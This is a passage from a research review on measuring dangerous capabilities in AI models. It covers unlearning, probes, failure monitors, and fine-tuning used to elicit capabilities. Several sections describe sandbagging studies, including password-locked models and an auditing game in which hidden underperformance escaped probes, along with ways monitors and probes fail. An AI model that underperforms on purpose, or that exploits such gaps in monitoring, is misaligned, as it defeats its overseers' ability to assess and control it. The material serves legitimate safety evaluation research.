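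*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving models a search tool made their answers worse. The facts concerned 200 invented authors, so no model could have learned them in pretraining. The researchers took versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 that had learned these facts, applied three unlearning methods to make them forget some of the authors, and gave them a tool that searched a fixed local library. They scored each answer by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer. On average, search lowered the score from 29.7% to 12.9% on facts the models were meant to forget, and from 34.9% to 17.3% on facts they were meant to keep.

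This does not show successful forgetting. Qwen3 returned nothing in up to 58% of cases. Llama nearly always gave an answer, and with two of the unlearning methods it searched on about 96% of questions, but its answers got worse too. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning had left false beliefs that clashed with the search results. The scoring may also have contributed, because a model answering from training is likely to repeat the expected wording, while one answering from a search result may word the same fact differently.

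The cause is hard to establish. The researchers did not test the original models with the search tool, so unlearning may have had nothing to do with the problem. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the library contained the forgotten facts. Its description of the data lists records for all 200 authors, but a diagram indicates that there were none for the forgotten ones. The score on the facts to be kept does not depend on this, and it fell by about as much. Most likely, these agents were bad at using this tool, and a more capable agent might well not have the same difficulty.

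Another result from the study matters more for safety testing. Of the three unlearned versions of Qwen3, the one that seemed to have forgotten the most when tested alone scored highest on the forgotten facts once it had both a stored memory and search. It scored 16.8% alone and 36.9% with both. A developer who chose an unlearning method by testing the model alone would have chosen the worst of the three for this agent. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), reaches the same general conclusion that tests of a model alone cannot establish that information is gone from a system with memory and tools.

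### Whether the fact was really gone

If an unlearned model completes a task, it may not have needed the fact, or it may never have lost the fact. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) investigated this in *Representational Inertia* using activation stitching. They ran a WMDP biology question through Zephyr-7B and an unlearned copy of it. At one layer, they replaced the copy's hidden states with the original's, and the copy's remaining layers then produced the answer.

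The original model answered 65.0% of the questions correctly. Three copies, each made with a different unlearning method, scored 30.3%, 24.2% and 46.0%. With stitching at a suitable layer, all three scored between 62% and 66%. The copies' later layers could therefore still turn the right hidden states into the right answer, though the copies usually failed when they had to produce those states themselves.

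The recovery is less surprising than it sounds for RMU and ELM, because they change only three or four early layers, so nearly all the layers after the stitch were identical to the original model's. The remaining method, SimNPO, retrains the whole network, so its recovery is better evidence that unlearning can leave the later processing intact.

The stitched score does not show which facts a copy still stores. Sharma and Trivedi gave the original the same questions with the answer options in a different order. The stitched RMU copy chose the letter correct in the original's version 60.6% of the time, and the letter correct in its own version only 12.6% of the time. They conclude that the original's hidden states carry the answer into the copy. But the test cannot show where the fact was stored, because those hidden states also carry the question, and later layers may have added the fact.

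An experiment that used only the unlearned copy gave more direct evidence. The researchers took the difference between its average hidden state on WMDP biology questions and its average on general questions, and removed that direction from its hidden states at one layer. The RMU copy's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9%, recovering about half of what it had lost, and the ELM copy's rose from 24.1% to 39.4%. Adding a random direction of the same size made almost no difference. So these copies had kept some of the knowledge, and unlearning had mainly made it harder to reach.

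Probing the same copies gave different results depending on the probe. One probe, trained to predict the letter of the correct answer from the RMU copy's hidden states, was right 33% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Another scored each option separately and was right 48% of the time. A developer who had tried only the first probe would have concluded that almost none of the knowledge was left.

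### Facts worked out from other knowledge

A model may also be able to reconstruct a forgotten fact from others it has kept. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, point out that after unlearning, a model may be unable to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent of his home country. In August 2026 they published a test that probes each forgotten fact with one direct question and six kinds of question that need more than one step of reasoning. Some of these require following a chain of facts, and others require ruling out alternatives or reasoning backwards from something false.

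They measured forgetting as the share of a model's earlier accuracy that it had lost:

F = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

If accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, F would be 75%. An F of zero means unlearning had no effect on that kind of question.

The results varied greatly with the form of the question. With one unlearning method, Llama 3.1 lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 33% on questions that involved ruling out alternatives. With another method, RMU, the losses were 22% and 81%. The researchers tested six methods on three models, and in 17 of the 18 combinations, accuracy fell less on at least one kind of reasoning question than on direct questions. Because there were six kinds of reasoning question, some of these differences could be due to chance, but many are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

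Qian and colleagues also tried to recover forgotten facts without giving the models any new information. They sampled many answers to the same question, repeated its key words, or stored the model's weights at lower precision. They report that the models remained highly vulnerable to these methods, and that facts were often easier to recover through multi-step questions than direct ones.

Not all of these successes show that a fact was still in the weights. One test question asks on which continent a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship. A model that no longer stored the fact that he was French could still infer Europe from his name. For someone who wants to prevent harm, it may not matter whether the model retrieved the answer or inferred it. But to prevent the inference, a developer would also have to remove the supporting facts, many of which would be ordinary knowledge that other users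 need.

The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained on filtered data are a better example of inference from general knowledge, because the filter removed viral proteins before training began. As these models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved 36% as much as those of the unfiltered models (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). Filtering harmed predictions of whether a viral protein stays stable less than predictions of how well a virus functions, probably because protein folding follows much the same physics in every organism. Some of the improvement may have come from close relatives of viral proteins that this filter left in the data.

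*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test of whether language models can do this. Researchers would remove a scientific result from a model, along with all the knowledge that directly supports it, then ask the model to derive the result again from basic principles and tools. The paper does not report such an experiment. The test would depend on unlearning that really removes knowledge, and the copies of Zephyr-7B suggest that current methods often do not.

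### When removing facts still helps

Supporters of removal can accept these findings and still argue that a fact stored in the weights is more useful than one the model has to fetch. An agent searches only for information it has identified as missing. A model that has stored the fact that a particular reagent spoils at room temperature can account for it unprompted, but without that fact it may not check. A search may also return ten plausible pages of which only one is right, and identifying it can require the knowledge the developer removed.

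Each search can also go wrong, and even a low error rate adds up when a task depends on many facts. Searches take time and money, and they leave records that a search company or the model's developer could monitor. None of the studies above measured how much these burdens would hinder an attacker, so this part of the reply rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

*Deep Ignorance* adds that when hazardous information is easy to find, a model with a search tool probably gives people little extra help, because they could search for it themselves. This argument is persuasive for single questions but much less so for long tasks, where the model also does the work. A person could read the same security pages as a leading AI agent and still be unable to break into a well-defended company network.

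Removal therefore seems most useful for tasks that depend on many obscure or restricted facts at once, and where mistakes take a long time to notice. One example is finding out why an unusual laboratory procedure keeps failing, because the explanation may be in one sentence of an old thesis and a wrong guess can waste days. Removal also helps more when the developer controls the model's tools. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could keep hazardous biology out of its model and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

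Removal helps much less when the procedure is in a published manual and errors show up quickly, as with the DNA kit and the laboratory robot. This also applies to most hacking, where the target's own software contains much of what the attacker needs to know and a failed command wastes only a few seconds. Removal also gives little protection against an attacker who has an expert's help. The expert would need to collect the relevant papers only once, and an open-weight model could then search them on a private computer, leaving no record with a search company.

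## What internal tests can read about procedures and plans

An open-weight model working from an expert's collection of papers may process tens of thousands of tokens before it finishes a task or fails. Most of these tokens are its own notes, passages from the papers and output from its programs. A developer would like to learn from the model's hidden states whether it could finish, without running the whole task.

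### Why a long task is hard to read from inside

A probe reads the hidden state at one layer and one token, but an agent on a long task keeps its intermediate results in written reasoning, files and tool outputs. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) collected 22,714 runs of coding agents, with a median length of 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens. If an agent saves a list of failed tests to a file at step 10 and reopens it at step 40, the hidden states in between need not contain the list.

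Hidden states from written reasoning vary greatly in how much useful information they contain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. On average, only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B produced the right answer. Some of the others may have held useful information that the model could not use after the transfer, but a tester who read one state at random could easily pick an uninformative one.

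The skills that decide the outcome are also general. Checking a calculation, noticing that a command has failed and going back to an earlier plan are as useful for repairing a website as for attacking one, so the hidden states need not mark these skills as hazardous. The word lists in DANGERLENS, which could reveal "phishing", could hardly reveal the habit of checking one's work. A probe that did find this habit would probably find it in most capable models, so the developer would learn little about any particular dangerous task.

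Some of the relevant hidden states arise only if the model gets far enough into an attack. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, so testers have no hidden states from the later steps to examine. They could give it a record of a stronger model's first 20 steps and read its hidden states from there, but with the same setup they could just as easily let GLM-5.2 continue and see whether it succeeded.

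### Reading what a request calls for

Researchers can nevertheless read some things about a task before the model has written a word. *Structured but Silent*, published in October 2026, introduces TACIT, a method that sorts requests into eight classes by the abilities they call for. The classes come from three yes-or-no questions: whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or a comparison, and whether it changes anything in the outside world. If a user asks an assistant to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest first, the answer to all three is yes.

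The researchers trained a probe for each question on 1,600 requests and tested the probes on 920 others, using four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The probes got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, depending on the model. Classifiers that used only the words of the request reached 83% to 86%, so most of the probes' accuracy did not require access to the model.

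A harder test used 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a question about live inventory, but the request itself includes the number. The probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, while the text-only classifiers managed 36% to 39%. The hidden states evidently contain information about the request beyond its vocabulary, although misleading vocabulary often caused errors in the probes too. When the researchers asked the models to classify the 920 ordinary requests in words, the models did worse than the probes, getting 54% to 69% fully correct. This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, while the models were given four.

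None of this measures whether a model can do what a request calls for. A person can tell that a letter needs translating into Hungarian without knowing any Hungarian. Likewise, a probe could correctly detect from a model's hidden states that a request needs a web search even if the model had never completed one. The experiments did not include multi-step planning or any tool use.

### Plans a few words or a few edits ahead

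Evidence of planning is closer to what a developer wants to know. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning for a later word only if its hidden states already encode that word and the encoding affects the words that come before it. A probe can establish only the first condition, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls for causal evidence as well.

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing, which follows how features inside a model influence one another and its output, and found a model planning ahead as it wrote verse. *ParaScopes* (2025) describes such analysis as some of the strongest evidence for planning in language models. The poetry result shows that a model that produces one token at a time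 can still prepare for a later one. But a line of verse is only a few words long, and writing it doesn't involve waiting for a tool to return a result.

Silva and colleagues looked for something similar over much longer stretches. Two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on real software projects, and the researchers ran each project's tests after every edit. They then trained probes to predict from a model's hidden state whether the current version of the program would pass. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.50 for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained on one set of programming tasks scored 0.63 to 0.78 on another set without retraining.

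Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the program would pass a given number of steps later. In Laguna, the best scores fell from about 0.8 for the current program to about 0.55 on one set of tasks and 0.65 on the other for the program 25 steps ahead. They call how far ahead the probes can predict the agent's "latent programming horizon".

The 25-step figure probably exaggerates how far ahead these agents plan. Each program kept its label until the next edit, and the median run had only two edits, so the program 25 steps later may often have been the same one. A probe that detected only the current program's label would then appear to predict later results. The scores also levelled off slightly above chance, and were still about 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. This could happen if the probe detected that some projects are easier than others. A better test of planning would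 use only stretches in which a failing program later became a passing one, or the reverse. Silva and colleagues note that their probes do not show whether the agent uses the information.

*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim. Its probes predict whether an agent is about to need something from its memory, using the hidden state just before the agent acts.

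An agent on a difficult task also needs an alternative when its first approach fails. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a probe could read the path that a model had not chosen in a simple symbolic puzzle. The probe was right on 2.0% of matched pairs of puzzles, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%. A follow-up experiment showed that when there are few options, a probe that identifies the chosen one can also identify the unchosen one by elimination, so even a good score might not be evidence that the model had considered it. After Sion redesigned the puzzles to prevent this, accuracy was 52.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Sion concludes only that this probe did not find the unchosen path in these puzzles, since another probe might have found it.

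### Predicting success from the question

Instead of looking for a plan, researchers can train a probe directly on outcomes, as Ashuach and colleagues did with factual and mathematical questions.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple version. They averaged the hidden states for trivia questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction:

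w = μ_right − μ_wrong

The further a question's hidden state lies along the direction w, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a useful direction. Without retraining, the same direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. But it did little better than chance on multi-step school mathematics problems.

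The direction therefore seems to track whether a model can recall a fact, but a long task depends at least as much on reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent correct recall and correct reasoning differently. A developer could not assume that a probe trained on virology questions would predict whether a model can design an experiment.

Probes trained on mathematics and programming problems do better on such problems, but become less reliable when the model reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss at three levels of reasoning effort.

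| Reasoning effort | Mathematics problems solved | AUROC of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 |

At high effort, a small neural network scored 0.76 on the same hidden states, so they still held some information that a weighted sum could not extract. But scores probably fell overall because the probe reads the model before it starts to reason, and the longer the model reasons, the more the outcome depends on that reasoning. An agent's task may take hours, so a probe that reads only the opening request would probably miss even more.

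Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared two kinds of difficulty, using competition problems that many students had attempted. A probe could rank the problems by how hard students found them (correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) better than by how often the model solved them (0.40 to 0.64). A probe meant to measure what a model can do may therefore partly measure what people find hard.

### Predicting success during an agent's run

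Reading the hidden states again after each action should help, because by then the agent has done some of the work. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tried this with three small models (1.7 to 7 billion weights) on a crafting game and a simulated online shop. After the agent's first action, a probe predicted failure about as well as a monitor of the agent's outward behaviour did at its best. That monitor became useful only around the third or fourth round. By stopping runs that seemed likely to fail, the researchers cut generated tokens by up to 60%, while aiming to let 90% of the successful runs finish.

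These savings are real, but they may come from the probe detecting which tasks are difficult. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming, in which an agent attempted two tasks ten times each and solved one of them nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes makes 100 pairs. The predictor would give the failure the higher risk in 81 pairs, the same risk in 18 and the lower risk in one. With each tie counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.90, even though it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task.

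The usual AUROC is an average of two different scores:

A = v × A_same + (1 − v) × A_different

A_same compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. A_different compares all other pairs, and v is the share of pairs from the same task and model. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, v was below 0.07%, so one could learn almost nothing about A_same from the usual score.

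They then tested probes on the runs that Silva and colleagues had collected, which included ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. The probes read the hidden states after one to ten turns and had an average A_same of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. For Laguna, the data ruled out an A_same of about 0.55 or higher. The probes could identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on, which would help them tell hard tasks from easy ones.

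This is consistent with the finding that probes can detect whether the current program works. That probe assessed the program as it stood at any point in a run, while these probes were tested on predicting the final outcome from the first few turns. Predictions from the agent's visible behaviour also improved as runs progressed. In one collection of coding runs, A_same rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

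They improved less for stronger agents. Across 17 models, behaviour predicted failure best for the weakest, at 0.832, and no better than chance for the two strongest. Safety assessments focus mostly on strong models, for which this kind of early warning is least dependable. Results from small models in a crafting game may not carry over to strong models for the same reason.

Studies of written reasoning have the same weakness. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) examined 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 to solve problems. An estimate of each problem's difficulty, made without reading the attempt, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that reads a model's hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes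 for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple rule based on length outperformed two probes meant to find where a chain of reasoning goes wrong in all 20 comparisons.

### Harmful words, harmful actions and likely responses

A probe that recognises dangerous subjects could miss a dangerous procedure made of ordinary actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice, and the agent pays the correct amount to the correct supplier. The payment looks harmless by itself and is unsafe only because the user did not authorise it.

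In *Agent Safety from Within* (September 2026), Jiao and Anderson compared how models represent harmful content and unsafe tool use. For each kind of harm, they took pairs of agent runs that differed only in that respect and found the direction in the hidden states that best separated the unsafe runs from the safe ones. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to zero through most layers. Unstable directions don't explain this result, because directions found from separate halves of the pairs for one kind of harm had a similarity as high as 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another.

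Each direction also ranked the other kind of harm less accurately than its own. A developer who searched a model only for harmful content would therefore have weak evidence about whether it recognises unsafe actions. However, the pairs for unsafe tool use were narrow. Both versions in a pair had the same messages and actions, and differed only in the tool's description, which lacked some information in the unsafe version. Other kinds of unsafe action might look different inside a model.

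Jiao and Anderson then trained a probe on runs from six safety benchmarks. Their method is also called TACIT, but it is unrelated to the one that sorts requests. On new runs from those benchmarks, the probe scored 80.7 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, while the best existing safety classifier scored 62.3. But when they left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the average fell to 62.6, hardly better than the classifier's 61.1 in that comparison. Much of what the probe had learned seems to have been specific to the benchmarks.

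A probe that detects harmful requests does not necessarily predict how the model will respond to them. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic scene of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests gives a score of 0.998, but another probe, trained to predict unsafe responses, gives 0.069, and the model refuses.

The second probe used the hidden state at the end of the request, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the response would be unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.983. It still scored 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so it was not just recognising dangerous subjects. On three other models, the scores ranged from 0.889 to 0.938. Other language models supplied the labels, so any mistakes they shared would have affected both the training and the test. Still, a probe trained on behaviour can evidently predict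 that behaviour well, at least for a single reply. Whether a model will attempt a harmful task is much easier to predict than whether the attempt will work, because the first may already be determined when the model finishes processing the request.

### Whether internals add anything to the transcript

An agent leaves a long record of its reasoning and actions, so a useful internal test should reveal something that a careful reader of this record would miss. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a system called CHIVE. It looks for odd behaviour in a model, such as a strange coding mistake, and then edits the prompt to find out what changes the behaviour. The results provide questions with known answers about whether a given edit would have changed what the model did.

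The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 answer such questions. Sometimes it read only the transcript, and sometimes it could also make five calls to one of three tools that describe a model's hidden states in words or as lists of concepts. None of the tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers changed the model under study, the model making the predictions and the tools' settings.

The tools occasionally helped. One showed that a model was probably generating a whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which correctly suggested that misleading parameter names had caused a coding mistake. At other times, the tools' output left out important information or was misleading. It usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but it almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

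CHIVE tests explanations of mostly fairly simple behaviour, not capability. Karvonen and colleagues say that tools of this kind might be more useful for complicated behaviour, or for detecting that a model suspects it is being tested. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether such tools could find an ability to plan. But it suggests that anyone who claims to have found one with such a tool should compare the tool's results with the conclusions of someone who has read only the transcript.

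Where probes match a monitor that reads the text, their main advantage may be that they need less computation. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four probes with two text-reading monitors at detecting harmful responses. The text monitors had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, and the probes ranged from 0.965 to 0.982. But the probes needed far less computation because they used hidden states the model had already computed. A company could apply a probe to every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more computation.

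### A probe trained on task success

A developer might try to replace a dangerous behavioural test with a probe trained to predict whether a model finishes its tasks. Of all the internal tests, this one comes closest to measuring executable capability. It needs no list of hazardous concepts, and it could in principle detect planning, recall and error correction together, even if no one knows how the model represents them.

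Task difficulty makes such probes misleading as monitors of single runs, but it is less of a problem when assessing capability, because the developer wants to know how often the model would finish a task, not which attempts will fail. The probe must still measure what is difficult for this model, and do so better than someone could by only reading the task. That comparison is demanding, since one predictor cited by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.786 on programming tasks from the problem statement alone.

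A more basic obstacle is that the probe needs successful runs to learn from. If every run of the dangerous task fails, training can reduce the penalty by giving every hidden state a success probability close to zero. The resulting probe would match the test results perfectly but contain no information about what success would require. If some runs succeed, the developer already knows that the model can do the task.

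The number of successes needed can be large. Ruan and colleagues calculate what it takes to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a monitor will let through at least a given share of successful runs. Even if the monitor passes all n successes in the test, the highest share it can guarantee is:

0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successes, the guarantee is about 97.4%, and raising it to 99% takes 299. A model that finishes a task once in 100 attempts would need about 11,400 runs to produce 114 successes. Those runs would cost $570,000 at $50 each, the estimated cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on Zero Energy. Training a rough probe takes far fewer examples, as the trivia experiment showed, but the developer would then have little idea how far to trust it.

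The obvious way around this is to train the probe on harmless tasks and apply it to a dangerous one. Long tasks draw on general skills, which makes hazardous procedures hard to label but should make this transfer easier. The evidence for such transfer is mixed so far. Silva and colleagues' probes lost only a little accuracy when moved between two sets of programming tasks, but the sets were similar and the agents used the same scaffold. The trivia probe failed on mathematics, and Jiao and Anderson's probe lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks.

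The shift from ordinary programming to attacking a network, or from routine biology to work with a dangerous pathogen, would probably be larger than the shift between the two programming sets. The dangerous task may also be harder than any task in the probe's training data. Before relying on such a probe, a developer could train it on short harmless tasks and test whether it predicts success on much longer harmless ones, which can be run safely. None of these studies reports that experiment.

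Even an imperfect probe could help a developer decide when to run the longest tests. Companies produce many versions of a model during training and can't put each one through weeks of simulated laboratory work. They could retrain the probe on harmless tasks for each version, since hidden states change between versions, and then apply it to the opening steps of a dangerous task. A sudden rise in the predicted chance of success would be a reason to run the full test early. The developer would also have reason to investigate a model that keeps failing tasks on which the probe predicts success, because it might be sandbagging. A low prediction would be much less useful, since the probe may have failed to transfer to the dangerous task, and the developer would still have to run the test.

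## What fine-tuning reveals and what it adds

When a model fails a dangerous task, a developer still needs to know how much more training the model would need to succeed. The developer can find out directly by fine-tuning it on similar tasks and running the test again. This can uncover abilities that no probe was designed to detect. But success after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show whether the training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

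### How training changes a model

To train a model on demonstrations, researchers collect records of a person or another model doing the task well. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the same penalty as in pretraining, which is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. If a record shows an agent repairing a program, training raises the probability of the command that opens the right file, the remark that a test has failed, and the decision to undo an edit. It also raises the probability of the demonstrator's phrasing, so the model learns the demonstrator's style along with the skill.

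In reward training, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a checker scores each one 1 for success or 0 for failure. A simple version compares each score with the average for a group of attempts. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Reward training therefore needs at least an occasional success, whereas demonstrations can show a model something it would never have tried.

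After either kind of training, testers score the model on new, complete tasks. The score depends on whether the model recalls the necessary facts, combines them, chooses workable actions and recovers from mistakes. Testers do not have to name a concept or decide in advance which skill matters. If rereading error messages helps, training can strengthen that habit even if nobody would have thought to build a probe for it. But when a score rises from 20% to 60%, testers cannot tell from the score which part of the work improved.

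Scoring individual steps instead of whole tasks can make an agent seem to have declined when it has improved. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to write code over several turns and rewarded only the final result. During training, its score on whole tasks rose by 0.331, while the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.097.

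### Abilities hidden on purpose

To test whether fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities, researchers need a model known to have one. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models in 2024 by training them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to measure what a model could do, then tried to recover that performance without it.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice answer is only a letter, which is easy to memorise and contains much less information about how to do the task than a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too. The models were small, though, and most had learned to hide their abilities in a short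 round of fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, models that had been hiding an ability since the start of their training needed two to four times as much data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that the UK AI Security Institute organised. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and a second team had to work out which two. A model called Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and another, Oak, only on capture-the-flag exercises. Using transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team judged one of the five models correctly and was confident that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy.

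The probes had flagged Cedar. The investigators had trained them to distinguish statements made in an honest role from statements made in a dishonest one, and the probes' scores for Cedar were high across many tasks. But the probes also reacted to an honest model that the first team had trained to overuse double negatives, so the investigators did not rely on them. The probes failed on Oak, with scores no higher when it was underperforming than when the researchers supplied the password. Probes that the researchers later trained specifically to detect sandbagging also missed Oak.

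Fine-tuning worked much better. One correct demonstration of the task restored all the hidden performance in both models, although the investigators ran out of time and got the result for Oak only after the game. The demonstration usually had to come from the task being tested. A single answer to a science question raised Cedar's score on the capture-the-flag exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks barely improved its score on them. A developer who trained only on harmless tasks could therefore miss an ability that a model hides selectively. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help with either one.

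An improvement after fine-tuning did not reliably show that a model had been hiding something, because two honest models also gained about 10 points, one on science questions and the other on reasoning problems. Oak gained about 35 points on the capture-the-flag exercises, but the password had raised its score by only 13, so most of the improvement did not come from the ability the first team had hidden. The method may have inflated these gains somewhat, because the researchers trained for many rounds and kept the version with the best test score.

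Tic-tac-toe was the clearest example of training that adds something. After one demonstration, most of the models played almost perfectly, because their opponent always made the same replies and they could repeat the winning game move for move. Anyone who saw only the scores might have thought the models had already mastered the game and had been hiding it.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tasks they test, which removes hidden underperformance even if no one can prove it was there. They caution that full performance might be harder to recover in a model that underperforms strategically than in one trained to perform well only when given a password.

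Researchers can now get a similar result without changing the weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, altered the hidden states of eleven password-locked models and recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance. They measured this by scoring the models' answers, so the evidence of ability still came from behaviour rather than from finding a concept inside the model. The change they needed also depended on how the model had come to underperform, which an outside tester may not know. Training on demonstrations remains the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

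### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to simulate an attacker who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes that the attacker has skilled staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, it then used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer questions with a web browser. The training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a command line and a browser.

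Biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to fewer refusals and to browsing. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the altered model fell short of the expert score of 54%, even though OpenAI had created training data for this skill.

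Cybersecurity scores barely changed. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model, including the unaltered o3, scored 0% unless OpenAI gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

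Most of the failures OpenAI saw had little to do with security. The model started commands that ran past the time limit, made mistakes in its tool calls, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, which may explain why further training on security challenges added so little. Training it on successful runs by a stronger model, or having it choose the best of several possible next actions, never added more than four points.

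The biology and security tests illustrate different reasons a model can fail. A task is limited by knowledge if the model would succeed given the missing facts, and by execution if it would still fail with them. The biology questions were limited partly by knowledge, since browsing helped, and partly by the model's willingness to answer. The network attacks seem limited more by execution, but the hints make this less certain, because a hint can supply both a fact about the target and part of the plan. OpenAI tested biology with questions and security with long tasks, so the contrast may be due as much to the type of test as to the subject.

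Testers could separate these causes better by running the same long task before and after training, each time with and without the relevant documents. If the documents alone were enough, the model had lacked knowledge. If only training helped, the problem was more likely recall or execution. If neither helped, as with gpt-oss on the network attacks, the model would need a better scaffold, a much longer training run, or both.

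OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small and contained no previously unknown real-world software flaws, and that its scaffolds were simple. It also did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already do with them. METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. One was to report how many failures came from refusals and how many from lack of ability. METR also asked for clear criteria for OpenAI's "High" capability level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how far below that level the altered model fell.

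The result shows what OpenAI could get out of one model in the summer of 2025. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a hardened network in every run, so poor execution no longer limits the best models in the same way.

### Whether reward training reveals or teaches

If OpenAI's training had worked on the simulated networks, would that mean gpt-oss had the ability all along? Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reward training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compared models before and after reward training by giving each k attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

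The comparison can reverse as k, the number of attempts, grows. Suppose a base model (the model before reward training) has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance on the first problem and none on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% on average and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts, the base model has about a 99% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.95^100), while the trained model almost certainly solves the first but still can't solve the second.

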